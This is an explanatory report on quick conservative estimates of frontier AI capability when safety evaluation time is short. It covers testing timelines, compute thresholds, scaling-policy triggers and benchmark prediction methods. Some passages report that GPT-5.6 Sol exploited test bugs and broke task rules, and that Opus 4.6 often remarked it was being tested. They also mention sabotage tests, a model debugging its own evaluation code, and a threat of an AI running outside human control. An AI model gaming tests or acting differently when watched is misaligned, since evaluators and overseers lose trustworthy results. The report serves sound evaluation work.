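# Fast conservative estimates of AI capability and hazard when full evaluation cannot be finished in time

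## Why release decisions come before evaluation is finished, and what a quick estimate must do

Before a company releases a new general-purpose AI model, its staff and sometimes outside organisations test whether the model could do serious damage. They check, for example, whether it can give useful help with biological weapons, break into computer systems skilfully, or carry out AI research without people. The company considers the findings when deciding whether to release the model, to whom, and with what safeguards.

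A full evaluation consists of the tests, expert studies and analysis that a release decision would rest on if time allowed. It takes weeks or months, but the decision often comes within days. When it does, developers, evaluators and regulators have to work from a quick estimate. They generally want that estimate to err towards caution, because releasing a dangerous model by mistake can do far more harm than holding back a safe one.

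### The time evaluators get

An outside evaluation often needs at least 20 business days, according to two documents. One is the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* (2025), which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. Appendix 3.4 of the Code gives this minimum as appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods, according to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a compilation that an AI model researched and a person spot-checked. The other is AEF-1, a set of minimum operating conditions that several evaluation organisations have adopted, and its figure is reported in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

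Few disclosed testing periods come near that. Some of the figures below come from system cards, the reports that developers publish alongside their models. The cards used here are OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6. Other figures come from the nonprofit evaluator METR, from NPR and from miclchen.

| Model | Outside tester | Time with the model | Source |
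|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview (September 2024) | METR | 6 days | miclchen |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | 7 days, on an earlier version | OpenAI |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | 3 weeks | miclchen |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | METR | 2 weeks | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | 8 days | miclchen |
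| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | SecureBio | 4 business days | NPR |

METR's three weeks with GPT-5 come closest to the norm but still fall short of it. The list is not a fair sample of the industry, because many outside evaluations have no published duration. Accounts of how much testing time has shrunk also differ. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* summarizes a Financial Times report that GPT-4 had six months of testing, while OpenAI's o3 had only days in 2025. According to miclchen, METR said its own work on o3 and a smaller related model took three weeks.

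Claude Opus 4.6 is the clearest example of how a short testing window limits what evaluators can conclude. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had three working days, which it used to test whether the model would sabotage AI safety research inside a company. It found no sabotage, but warned that it had tried only a limited number of scenarios and that a model might misbehave too rarely for them to reveal it. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and related behaviour, received one checkpoint (a saved version of a model still in development) on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January. miclchen dates the release to 5 February. Apollo found no egregious misbehaviour, but the model stated so often that it was being tested that Apollo could infer little from its good behaviour. Better experiments would have taken significant time, so Apollo gave no formal assessment.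 In a statement that Anthropic published, it asked readers not to treat its work as evidence for or against the model.

Evaluators can also lose part of the time they are given. METR received its first checkpoint of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 4 November 2025 and a second on 7 November. On 12 November it learned that a bug might have affected the second checkpoint and that it should ideally rerun its tests. It sent OpenAI a preliminary report two days later. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, had agreed on five business days with GPT-6 Astra; it cut the scope of its assessment and got only four. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that a longer period allows evaluators to design tests for the particular model, adapt and debug them, and run them again. Apollo had no time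 to design model-specific tests.

Evaluators also get less testing done than the number of days before release suggests. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026), evaluators described sharing a single access point with other testers and quickly hitting its usage cap, so large test runs do not finish before release. Good tests have also become expensive. The head of EquiStamp, an evaluation company, told Axios about a request for a harder cybersecurity benchmark built on unpublished software flaws. Each flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and the company would be bidding against governments.

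Outside evaluators have little power to demand more time, because developers grant them access voluntarily. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research told NPR that outside testers often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that longer outside evaluations take up developers' staff time and can delay a launch. Developers' own staff also work under time pressure. Anthropic disclosed that, for this reason, its staff used Opus 4.6 to debug the software they were using to evaluate Opus 4.6. The company thought the risk was small in this case, but acknowledged that a model with bad aims could use such a role to influence its own results.

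Even a finished measurement may not settle the release decision. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its standard software tasks to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with 50% probability. The model exploited bugs in the test environment, or broke the rules of the task, more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup. The estimated time horizon was 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40) when METR counted those attempts as failures, 71 hours (13 to 11,400) when it excluded them, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust. It instead relied on quick estimates from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

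### Capability, hazard and the two ways of being wrong

Capability is what a model can do when someone prompts it properly and gives it tools and enough attempts. Hazard is the harm the model could cause, which depends on its behaviour, its safeguards and who uses it as well as on its capability. In the Code, the European Commission lists capabilities such as offensive cyber skill separately from propensities such as lawlessness, and from a third group of factors that includes access to tools, the number of users and how easily an attacker could remove the guardrails.

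A model's capability and the hazard it poses can differ greatly, as OpenAI's tests of GPT-4.5 showed. OpenAI asked the model long-form questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. Without its safeguards, the model scored 59% on one stage and between 0% and 28% on the others. With them, it scored 0% on every stage because it refused to answer. The refusals made the model less hazardous when ordinary users had access to it, but the knowledge was still available to anyone who found a way around them.

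Most tests are proxies, easy measurements that stand in for a quantity that is hard to measure. Anthropic uses "rule-out" evaluations as early proxies for its capability thresholds, the preset levels of capability at which it requires stronger safeguards. A model that does badly on these evaluations is presumably well short of the threshold, but one that does well may or may not have crossed it. Opus 4.6 roughly reached the marks that Anthropic had set for ruling out the automation of AI research, so the proxies could not show that it was below the threshold. Anthropic relied instead on qualitative impressions and a survey of 16 employees, none of whom believed that the model could fully replace a junior remote researcher.

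A quick estimate can miss a hazard by passing a dangerous model as safe (a false negative), or raise a false alarm by flagging a harmless model as dangerous (a false positive). Charnock and colleagues argue that better access and more time would reduce both errors. When the time is fixed, an evaluator can usually reduce missed hazards only by accepting more false alarms, and how many to accept depends on how bad each error would be. A conservative estimate deliberately accepts more false alarms, so when it is wrong, it is more likely to overstate the danger than to understate it.

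OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) is an example of such a judgement. After a few days of internal tests on Astra, then unreleased, the company announced on 7 August that it could not rule out cyber capabilities at the level its safety framework labels Critical. It had not shown that the model had them. When GPT-6 Astra launched, OpenAI reported that the model did meet the Critical threshold. The early caution was right, but one case is not enough to estimate how often such announcements would be false alarms.

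### Why a score is a lower bound

Raw test scores tend to understate what a model can do, which is the unsafe direction for an error. A model that solves a task by legitimate means can do that task, but when a model fails, the evaluator learns only that this prompt, these tools and this number of attempts did not produce a success. OpenAI therefore describes its results for GPT-4.5 as a lower bound on the model's potential capabilities. Further prompting, fine-tuning (extra training on selected examples), longer runs or different scaffolding (the software through which a model uses tools and works in steps) might bring out more. On one of Anthropic's automated tests of AI research skill, for example, Opus 4.6 performed more than twice as well with an experimental scaffold as with the standard one.

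A release decision needs an upper bound on the model's true capability, with a stated probability and under stated assumptions. If S is the observed score, C is the true capability on the same scale and T is the capability threshold, then testing establishes that S ≤ C, ignoring chance variation. The person who signs off the release wants a number U below T such that C ≤ U with a probability of, say, 95%. A low S does not provide that number, because C could still be on either side of T.

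The confidence intervals developers report with their scores do not show what a better test would find. OpenAI notes that its intervals for GPT-4.5 capture only the randomness in repeated attempts at the same problems, and that they can be too narrow when the dataset is very small. Taking the best of several results helps somewhat more. Anthropic tested multiple snapshots of Opus 4.6 from different points in training and counted the scores achieved by any of them in its final assessment, which it called a conservative approach. This protects against having picked a weak snapshot, but the scores will still be too low if the scaffold holds back every snapshot.

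S ≤ C can also fail. A model can score above its real ability if it finds the hidden answer to a task, as GPT-5.6 Sol did, or if its training data included the test questions. METR's standard practice of marking such attempts as failures restores the lower bound but also pushes it down, since a model that took a forbidden shortcut might have been able to complete the task without it.

### The parts of a quick estimate

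Methods for getting from a score to an upper bound measure different things, but they have the same parts: a quick measurement, a fitted relation between that measurement and the quantity that is slow to measure, an error term, a margin, and an action that follows from the result. An invented example with small numbers shows how these parts fit together.

Suppose that a full evaluation takes four weeks and gives a score from 0 to 100, and that a company has set its capability threshold at 60. It also has a quick test that takes one day. Twelve earlier models have gone through both. Their quick scores averaged 30, with a standard deviation of 12, and the line that best fits the twelve pairs is

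full score = 5 + 0.9 × quick score.

The new model scores 50 on the quick test, so the line predicts a score of 50 on the full evaluation, ten points below the threshold.

The earlier models did not sit exactly on the line, however; they scattered around it with a standard deviation of 4 points. For one new model, the allowance that gives a one-sided 95% bound is

1.81 × 4 × √(1 + 1/12 + (50 − 30)²/1584) ≈ 8.4 points.

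The multiplier 1.81 comes from Student's t-distribution for twelve models and a line with two fitted numbers, and 1584 is the sum of the squared distances of the twelve quick scores from their average. The last term under the root grows as the new model's quick score gets further from that average, and a new frontier model's score tends to be far from it. The upper bound is now 58.4, barely under the threshold.

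The company then adds a margin, an amount meant to cover a known source of error. It ran all its tests, quick and full, with one plain scaffold, and its engineers think a better scaffold could add 5 points. The fitted line does not account for this, because the plain scaffold also lowered the full scores of all twelve earlier models. The margin raises the bound to 63.4, which is over 60, so the company applies the stronger safeguards at once and completes the full evaluation afterwards.

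If that evaluation, done with the better scaffold, gives 54, the company has had a false alarm and has kept unnecessary safeguards in place for some weeks. Without the five-point margin, it would have released the model on a bound of 58.4, and if the true value were 61, it would have missed a hazard. The margin decided the outcome, and it had to come from engineering judgement because no statistic in the example could have supplied it.

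METR's assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is a real example of this pattern. METR measured a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% interval of 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. For the fitted relation, it used the growth of time horizons across OpenAI's models over several years and projected it forward to April 2026, assuming that OpenAI might have had equally capable models in internal use 60 days earlier. For the error term, it took the 97.5th percentile of the projections, 13 hours 25 minutes. It then raised the ceiling to 20 hours to allow for other ways of extrapolating, and judged that a model at that ceiling would still fall short of what either of its two threat scenarios requires, a more than tenfold acceleration of AI research or an AI system that keeps itself running outside human control. It therefore rated the risk from six more months of development as very low. The rating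 assumes that no algorithmic breakthrough or exceptionally large increase in computing power breaks the trend, and METR could not rule out either.

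## First screens: training compute and distance from models already tested

The fastest way to estimate what a model can do is to calculate its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. This requires no testing, and developers can do it before training begins from a few known figures. Models trained with more compute are generally more capable, so a high total is a reason to look more closely. A second kind of screen compares a new model with the last fully evaluated one to determine whether the new one differs enough to need its own full evaluation.

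### Counting the operations

For most language models, training compute is roughly

6 × parameters × training tokens.

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the words or parts of words in the training data. Processing a token takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how each parameter should change takes about four more operations, for a total of about six. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters on any one token, and for these the formula counts only the parameters used.

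A model with 100 billion active parameters and 15 trillion training tokens gives

6 × (100 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 9 × 10²⁴ operations, or FLOP.

People outside the company can estimate a similar figure from the hardware. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which performs up to 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10²⁰ in a week. Training the model above would take about 48,000 of these chips a week at full speed, and longer in practice because chips do not reach their peak speed in real training runs. A company that rents out chips can therefore check a developer's figure without learning how the model works.

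### The lines in law

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Training the example model took 10% fewer operations than this threshold.

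California and New York both set their thresholds at 10²⁶ operations of training compute, about eleven times what the example model used. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) gives the figure for California's law, SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. New York's governor signed amendments to the state's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that the state has already opened its registration portal. Under the New York law, any developer above the threshold must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also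 publish a safety framework and summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk. President Biden set a federal threshold at 10²⁶ in a 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked, according to the law journal article *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*.

The laws and their academic defenders differ on which operations to count. The worked example covers only pre-training, the long first run on a large body of text. Developers then improve the model with fine-tuning and with reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts and training rewards the good ones. The California and New York laws count these later stages too. A recital of the EU act also counts them, along with the computation used to generate artificial training data.

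Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, because the known relations between compute and performance are based on it, other companies repeatedly fine-tune the same model, and fine-tuning adds little, usually around 1% of the pre-training total and at most about 14% among the large models they knew of. For the example model, though, adding 1% would bring the total to 9.1 × 10²⁴, while adding 14% would bring it to 1.03 × 10²⁵, which is over the EU line. The third reason also depends on how developers train their models. If a company used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training, leaving out the reinforcement learning would halve the figure.

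### Why compute is a filter

Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds as a way to choose which models deserve scrutiny. Tests of dangerous capabilities track risk better, but they cost more and come later, whereas a regulator can learn a model's training compute before the model exists. Developers also gain little by actually using less compute to stay under the threshold, since this usually produces a weaker model. Because compute is expensive, small companies would mostly fall below a high threshold.

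The same authors call compute a crude proxy for capability and a cruder one for risk, so a compute threshold will catch some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones. They would therefore use the threshold to trigger notification and evaluation, then choose a model's safeguards based on the evaluation results. They accept precautionary safeguards based on compute alone, provided the developer can remove them if they prove unnecessary.

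This makes compute useful to someone who has only a few days. If a new model is above the threshold, the developer can put temporary safeguards in place and begin testing. A model below the threshold is harder to judge, because a legal threshold doesn't come with an error rate. Nobody can work out from the 10²⁵ threshold how likely a model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ operations is to have a given capability.

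### A bound from compute with a measured error

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to providing a conservative bound based on compute. It estimates how high a model trained with a given amount of compute could score once developers had finished improving it. The data covered about 5,000 models with existing results and more than 2,000 newly tested for the study, all with estimates of pre-training compute. Most were open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, so the data showed what many different teams had achieved with the same base models.

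An ordinary fitted line runs through the middle of the data, and about half of all models beat it. Zhang and colleagues instead estimated the 0.98 quantile, the score that 98% of models at a given level of compute do not exceed. They gave it the form

q(z) = y₀ + L × σ(a + βz),

where z is the base-10 logarithm of pre-training compute and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) is the S-shaped logistic function. The curve starts from a floor y₀, can rise by at most L, and never falls as compute increases. The numbers a and β set where and how steeply it rises.

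The fitting method applies a penalty of 0.98 when a model scores one point above the curve and 0.02 when it scores one point below. The actual calculation used a slightly smoothed version of this penalty. Underestimating a model, which is the unsafe error, therefore carries 49 times the penalty of overestimating it by the same amount, so the best-fitting curve sits high enough that only about 2% of models are above it.

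Zhang and colleagues chose a high quantile rather than the maximum because single results can mislead. One modified version of a small Llama model scored 0.83 on a set of hard reasoning tasks, while the next best model built on the same base scored 0.36. The higher-scoring model's name included "Benchmaxx", which suggests training aimed at the benchmark, although they did not establish the cause. Ignoring such a result makes sense if the score is inflated, but is less safe if the developers found a real improvement that others could copy. The curve can't be used to distinguish these cases.

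Zhang and colleagues then backtested the curve. They divided the models on a public leaderboard into four periods, the first ending in June 2024 and the other three lasting three months each, up to March 2025. They fitted the curve to one period's models and checked what share of the next period's models fell below it. The table gives the backtest result and the value at 10²⁴ operations of a curve fitted to all four periods together.

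| Benchmark | What it tests | Attainable score at 10²⁴ operations | Did the curve hold in the next period? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | Hard reasoning tasks | 0.70 | Yes, coverage within 2 points of 98% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 0.42 | Yes, within 2 points |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge across many subjects | 0.56 | Yes, within 2 points |
| MUSR | Multi-step reasoning about stories | 0.54 | Yes, within 2 points |
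| IFEval | Following explicit instructions | 0.83 | Slightly too low at first |
| MATH Level 5 | Hard competition mathematics | 0.54 | Too low, above all at first |

These are good results for such a quick method. But the curve is supposed to leave only 2% of models above it, so 96% coverage means twice as many exceptions as intended. Compute also accounts for only part of the success, and much of the protection came from setting the estimates high. Averaged over tasks and periods, the curve's coverage was off by 2.2 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute.

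Zhang and colleagues tested about 2,400 further models, released between April 2024 and March 2026, that were not on the leaderboard. On most tasks, the old bounds still lay above the best new scores. The main exception was mathematics, where the bound had risen, mostly for models trained with a lot of compute. In a separate fit based on model size, the attainable mathematics score for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 0.03 at the start of the data to 0.94 at the end. Part of that rise may reflect extra compute, since newer models of the same size often train on more data.

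Comparing base models with their post-trained versions suggests why mathematics behaved differently. Post-training raised scores most in mathematics and instruction following, the same two areas where the curve was too low. It added much less on the other four benchmarks. A compute bound is therefore likely to go out of date fastest for skills that developers can improve with few resources after pre-training. Before relying on the curve for a dangerous skill, an evaluator would want to know whether the skill is one of these.

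Evaluators can keep the curve current without testing every model. Zhang and colleagues developed a selection method that favours the models that most reduce the curve's uncertainty and spreads them across levels of compute. They recovered almost the same boundaries as full testing with about 20% of the budget, and 5% was enough on GPQA and MUSR.

Even an up-to-date curve has limits as a safety bound. In their backtest, Zhang and colleagues checked new models only at levels of compute that the earlier period had also covered. The backtest therefore does not show how well the curve would hold for a model trained with more compute than any before it, which is often the kind awaiting a release decision. The six benchmarks also do not measure help with weapons or cyberattacks.

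### How far a model has moved since the last full test

A developer that has already evaluated one of its models thoroughly can ask a narrower question, whether the new model is different enough to need the same treatment. From October 2024 to February 2026, Anthropic answered it with what it called a preliminary assessment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) called for full testing of a model in either of two cases:

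- on automated tests in areas relevant to risk, the model had gained the equivalent of a fourfold rise in effective compute since the last fully tested model; or
- six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements in drawing out its abilities had accumulated.

The official in charge of the policy could also order full testing at any time. A model that met none of these conditions needed no further tests.

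Effective compute accounts for both raw compute and better training methods. A new model's effective compute is the amount of compute the old model's training recipe would need to reach the same performance. Suppose the old model used 2 × 10²⁵ operations. The new one used 4 × 10²⁵, and its better methods multiply its effective compute by 2.5. Its effective compute is then 10²⁶ operations, five times the old model's, so it needs full testing. Without the better methods, the rise would be only twofold and full testing could wait for the six-month limit.

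Both triggers were measured from the last fully evaluated model, so a company could not avoid testing by releasing a series of slightly better models. The two triggers would also take about the same time to reach. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute grows about fourfold a year. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites estimates that better algorithms add the equivalent of another doubling every nine months, or about 2.5-fold a year. Combined, these raise effective compute tenfold a year, and a developer at that pace would reach a fourfold rise in about seven months.

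The first trigger's threshold of four looks more exact than the measurement behind it was. Anthropic called effective compute a fairly new concept and its measurement an open research question. It set the second trigger in calendar time because it had no good way to measure improvements made after pre-training.

The company had already loosened its original 2023 policy based on experience. That version required tests every three months and a sixfold buffer, meaning room for a model to scale up further before it reached a capability threshold. In its published record of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) reports that it finished one round of tests three days late and that it lengthened the interval to prevent rushed work. It also reports that the tests in one domain were not designed to establish the buffer, and that it could not predict a buffer with confidence using its techniques.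 The company relied on observation and rough predictions instead. It thought the risk was minimal while capabilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but expected it might need numerical predictions later.

The full testing that followed a trigger was supposed to finish within about a month, and Anthropic would treat a model as above a threshold unless the testing showed it was safely below. Version 3.0 of the policy replaced this system on 24 February 2026. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all publicly released models, plus any internal models whose risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those in earlier reports.

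Between reports, Anthropic publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. It also publishes one within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of those two kinds. Version 3.3 refined these rules in May 2026. The fourfold rise and the six-month limit are no longer triggers, and the policy sets no numerical threshold for "significantly".

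The new wording lets Anthropic respond to a sudden gain in one dangerous skill that an average over many tests would hide. However, it leaves outsiders with no figure they can use to check the decision. The fourfold trigger was a rough rule, but a company that recorded a fivefold rise and skipped the tests would clearly have broken it.

### Conditions for models behind the frontier

Developers whose models are well behind the best ones can use a different comparison. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a template policy for such companies. It treats a model as safe to develop and release, at least with respect to catastrophic risk, if three conditions hold:

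1. The model scores below set marks on every one of several general benchmarks, which places it behind the frontier of early 2024.
2. It scores well below human experts and the leading models of early 2024 on cheap tests related to biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI research.
3. Its developer has not specially trained it on chemical or biological data.

METR's template leaves the thresholds blank for each company to fill in, but lists scores for reference. On a test about laboratory protocols, for example, human experts scored 79%, OpenAI's o1-preview 73.1% and GPT-4o 57.4%. A company following the template would set its threshold significantly below these scores.

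The design is conservative because failing any one condition triggers more thorough evaluation. A model that scores above the threshold on a single programming test loses its exemption even if it does poorly on everything else. The third condition is needed because a fairly small model trained on biological sequences might be dangerous in a way that neither its training compute nor general benchmarks would reveal. METR says such biological design tools may need additional tests.

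The template requires a full capability evaluation once a model has left the exempt group. The developer repeats it for any model with at least four times the effective compute of the last one evaluated, and at least every six months. Anthropic used these intervals until February 2026.

### Dangerous models that the screens pass

Better algorithms make every fixed compute threshold less protective over time. If they halve the compute needed for a given level of performance every nine months, then in three years a developer can match a model trained today with 10²⁵ operations using one sixteenth of the compute, about 6 × 10²³ operations. A legal threshold set today to cover that model's capabilities would then miss new models with the same capabilities. Effective compute corrects for this in principle, because it measures performance.

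Work done after pre-training has a similar effect. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such enhancements can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. With enhancements of that size, the example model would perform like an unenhanced model trained with 4.5 × 10²⁵ to 1.8 × 10²⁶ operations. Its actual operation count would hardly change if the enhancements took little compute, so a law that counts the compute used for reinforcement learning may still miss most of the resulting gain in performance.

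Training compute counts can also leave out most of the compute behind a distilled model, meaning a small model that a developer trains on the outputs of a larger one. Suppose a student model has 20 billion active parameters and trains on 5 trillion tokens, which takes 6 × 10²³ operations. A teacher with 500 billion active parameters generated one trillion of those tokens. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so this took 10²⁴ operations. If regulators add this to the student's total, as the EU recital suggests, they get only 1.6 × 10²⁴. That total still excludes the teacher's own training, which might have taken 10²⁶ operations.

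New York's legislators anticipated this problem. The original RAISE Act, as published by the New York State Senate, also covered any model made by distilling a frontier model. The definition in the amending bill, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has no such clause.

Compute used at run time is even harder to include. Users can often get better answers by letting a model reason for longer or make many attempts. If the example model wrote 100,000 tokens of reasoning on each of 10,000 attempts at a problem, it would use about 2 × 10²⁰ operations, or roughly 0.002% of its training compute. Adding this would barely change the total, even though the model might solve a problem in 10,000 attempts that it would not solve in one. A useful rule would need a separate limit for run time, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot control how much compute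 its users use.

Sudden gains are a problem for both compute thresholds and rules based on distance from models already tested. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* describes how early versions of GPT-3 scored near zero on arithmetic until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² operations, when performance jumped. Some researchers think such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring and that the underlying ability grows smoothly. But harm often depends on full success, because an attack that almost works may do no damage. If a dangerous skill can appear this way within a fourfold rise in effective compute, a model could acquire it without triggering a full test.

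### The reply from defenders of compute thresholds

Supporters of compute thresholds accept most of these weaknesses. The autumn 2024 Transformer article *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that the realistic alternative is worse. Without a first filter, every developer would have to run expensive tests for dangerous capabilities on every new model, including thousands that plainly pose no such danger. Many startups, unlike the largest companies, could not afford this. Other filters, such as the number of users, track capability less well and often can be measured only after release.

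Lawmakers can also repair the thresholds, according to Transformer, by counting reinforcement learning or even run-time compute, or by extending the rules to any model with capabilities similar to those of models above the line. Heim and Koessler want regulators to revise the thresholds as the technology changes. They warn that the right direction is unclear, because more efficient algorithms are a reason to lower a threshold but evidence that the models above it are harmless is a reason to raise it. California has made some provision for revision by letting its Department of Technology advise legislators on redefining which developers SB 53 covers, according to a California State Assembly document on the law.

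The reply is convincing on false alarms. If crossing the line leads only to an evaluation, the developer of a harmless model loses some time and money and can then proceed. The reply is weaker on missed hazards, since a dangerous model below the line never reaches the second stage. Of the proposed repairs, only the clause about similar capabilities deals with this directly, and Transformer admits that it is "a bit of a fudge". To know whether the clause applies, a developer has to measure what its model can do, which adds expense to the screen. A few cheap benchmarks, like those in METR's template, would keep that expense low.

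## Predicting a model's test results from a few of them

Developers can usually run some tests even in a few days. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, so a statistical model fitted to earlier results can estimate the missing scores from the available ones. The calculation takes little time and, unlike a compute screen, uses evidence about what the new model can do.

### Why a few tests can stand for many

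Suppose a table lists models' known scores, with one row for each model and one column for each benchmark. The benchmarks overlap heavily. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (Smola, 2026) gives the example of chemistry, where models that do well at the college level tend to do well at the high-school level too. Principal component analysis measures this overlap by finding the weighted combination of benchmarks that accounts for the most variation among models, then the combination that accounts for the most of what is left, and so on. For 5,452 models tested on the 57 subjects of MMLU, a general knowledge test, two components account for 90% of the variation. More varied collections need more components. Smola needed eight for 118 models and 114 benchmarks pooled from nine leaderboards.

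Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used these components for forecasting. They collected the scores of 77 open models on common tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. The main component, roughly a weighted average of all the tests, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and the top three together for about 97%. They then related a model's error rate E on some harder task to its values S₁, S₂ and S₃ on those three components:

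E ≈ h × σ(β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α).

σ is the same S-shaped logistic function as in the compute bound, and h, α and the βs are fitted numbers. Ruan and colleagues fitted such curves to weaker models and accurately predicted GPT-4's results on two sets of agent tasks, in which a model must act over many steps. On several other tasks, the components also predicted stronger models' scores much better than training compute did. Within one family of models, the components rise steadily with the logarithm of compute, but families differ in how much capability they get from the same compute.

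### Ability and difficulty on one scale

Item response theory is an older way to compare test results. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) describes it as a set of techniques for estimating the ability of those who take a test and the difficulty of its questions at the same time. In a common version, the probability of a correct answer is

P = σ(a(θ − b)),

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is its discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. With a = 1, a model of ability 2 has a 73% chance on a question of difficulty 1 and a 12% chance on one of difficulty 4.

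Researchers use this formula to shorten tests. They first fit a and b for every question, using the answers of models that have taken the whole test. They then estimate θ for a new model from its answers to a few informative questions, and use the formula to calculate its expected score on the rest. MetaBench, a test shortened this way, keeps 3% of the questions from six benchmarks.

These savings depend on good earlier data. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (Helm, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) tested item response theory when different models had answered different questions. On 18 tasks from the HELM leaderboard, with eight answers per task, the method's predictions were off by 34 points on average, whereas using the model's average on the eight questions was off by 9. Smola cites a 2025 study by Guanhua Zhang, Florian Dorner and Moritz Hardt in which many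 methods for choosing questions got worse when new models outperformed the old ones. Evaluators of frontier models are usually testing models that outperform the old ones.

The same curve can describe whole benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted

score = σ(α(C − D))

to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α sets how steeply scores rise. If a benchmark has D = 1 and α = 2, a new model that scores 73% on it has a capability of about 1.5. On a harder benchmark with D = 2 and the same α, the formula predicts a score of 27%.

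The research group Epoch AI uses this method for its Epoch Capabilities Index. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), the index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and scores every other model relative to them. If a model has several results on a benchmark, the index uses the highest, so that one poor test setup does not lower the estimate. The ranking does not seem to depend much on Epoch's choice of tests. *Messier* (2026) fitted a simpler version of the formula, with no discrimination term, to different tasks and got a ranking that broadly agreed with Epoch's.

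A single capability number doesn't show which kinds of task a model is unusually good or bad at, though. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, the Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. The fit also probably overestimates the difficulty of the hardest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them yet. Predictions for a stronger model would then be too low, which is the unsafe direction for an error.

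### How BenchPress fills in the missing scores

BenchPress, a method from Microsoft Research, uses more than one number to describe a model. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, began with public scores for 188 models on 316 benchmarks, which filled only 7.6% of the table. They merged near-duplicates and kept models with at least 15 scores and benchmarks with at least eight. This left 84 models, 133 benchmarks and 2,604 scores, or 23.3% of the cells. BenchPress fills in the other cells in four steps:

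1. **Logit transform.** It converts each percentage score s to log(s/(100 − s)). Scores of 50, 90 and 99 become 0, 2.2 and 4.6. This spreads out the scores near the top and bottom of the scale, where many models bunch together.
2. **Standardisation.** It subtracts each benchmark's average from the transformed scores and divides by the standard deviation, so that all benchmarks are on a common scale.
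3. **Rank-2 matrix completion.** It predicts each missing value as the model's average standardised score plus a correction, u₁v₁ + u₂v₂. The two u values belong to the model and the two v values to the benchmark.
4. **Inversion.** It reverses the standardisation and the logit transform to get back to an ordinary score.

To find the u and v values, BenchPress starts from random numbers. It holds the v values fixed and solves for the u values that best match the known scores, then holds the u values fixed and solves for the v values, and repeats. A penalty on large values keeps it from fitting noise in the data. BenchPress runs this procedure from ten random starts and averages the results.

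For example, suppose a new model's known scores are on average one standard deviation above the mean, and the correction for a missing benchmark is −0.2. The prediction is 0.8 standard deviations above that benchmark's mean. If the transformed scores on the benchmark have a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.9, the predicted transformed score is 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.12, which converts back to a score of about 75%.

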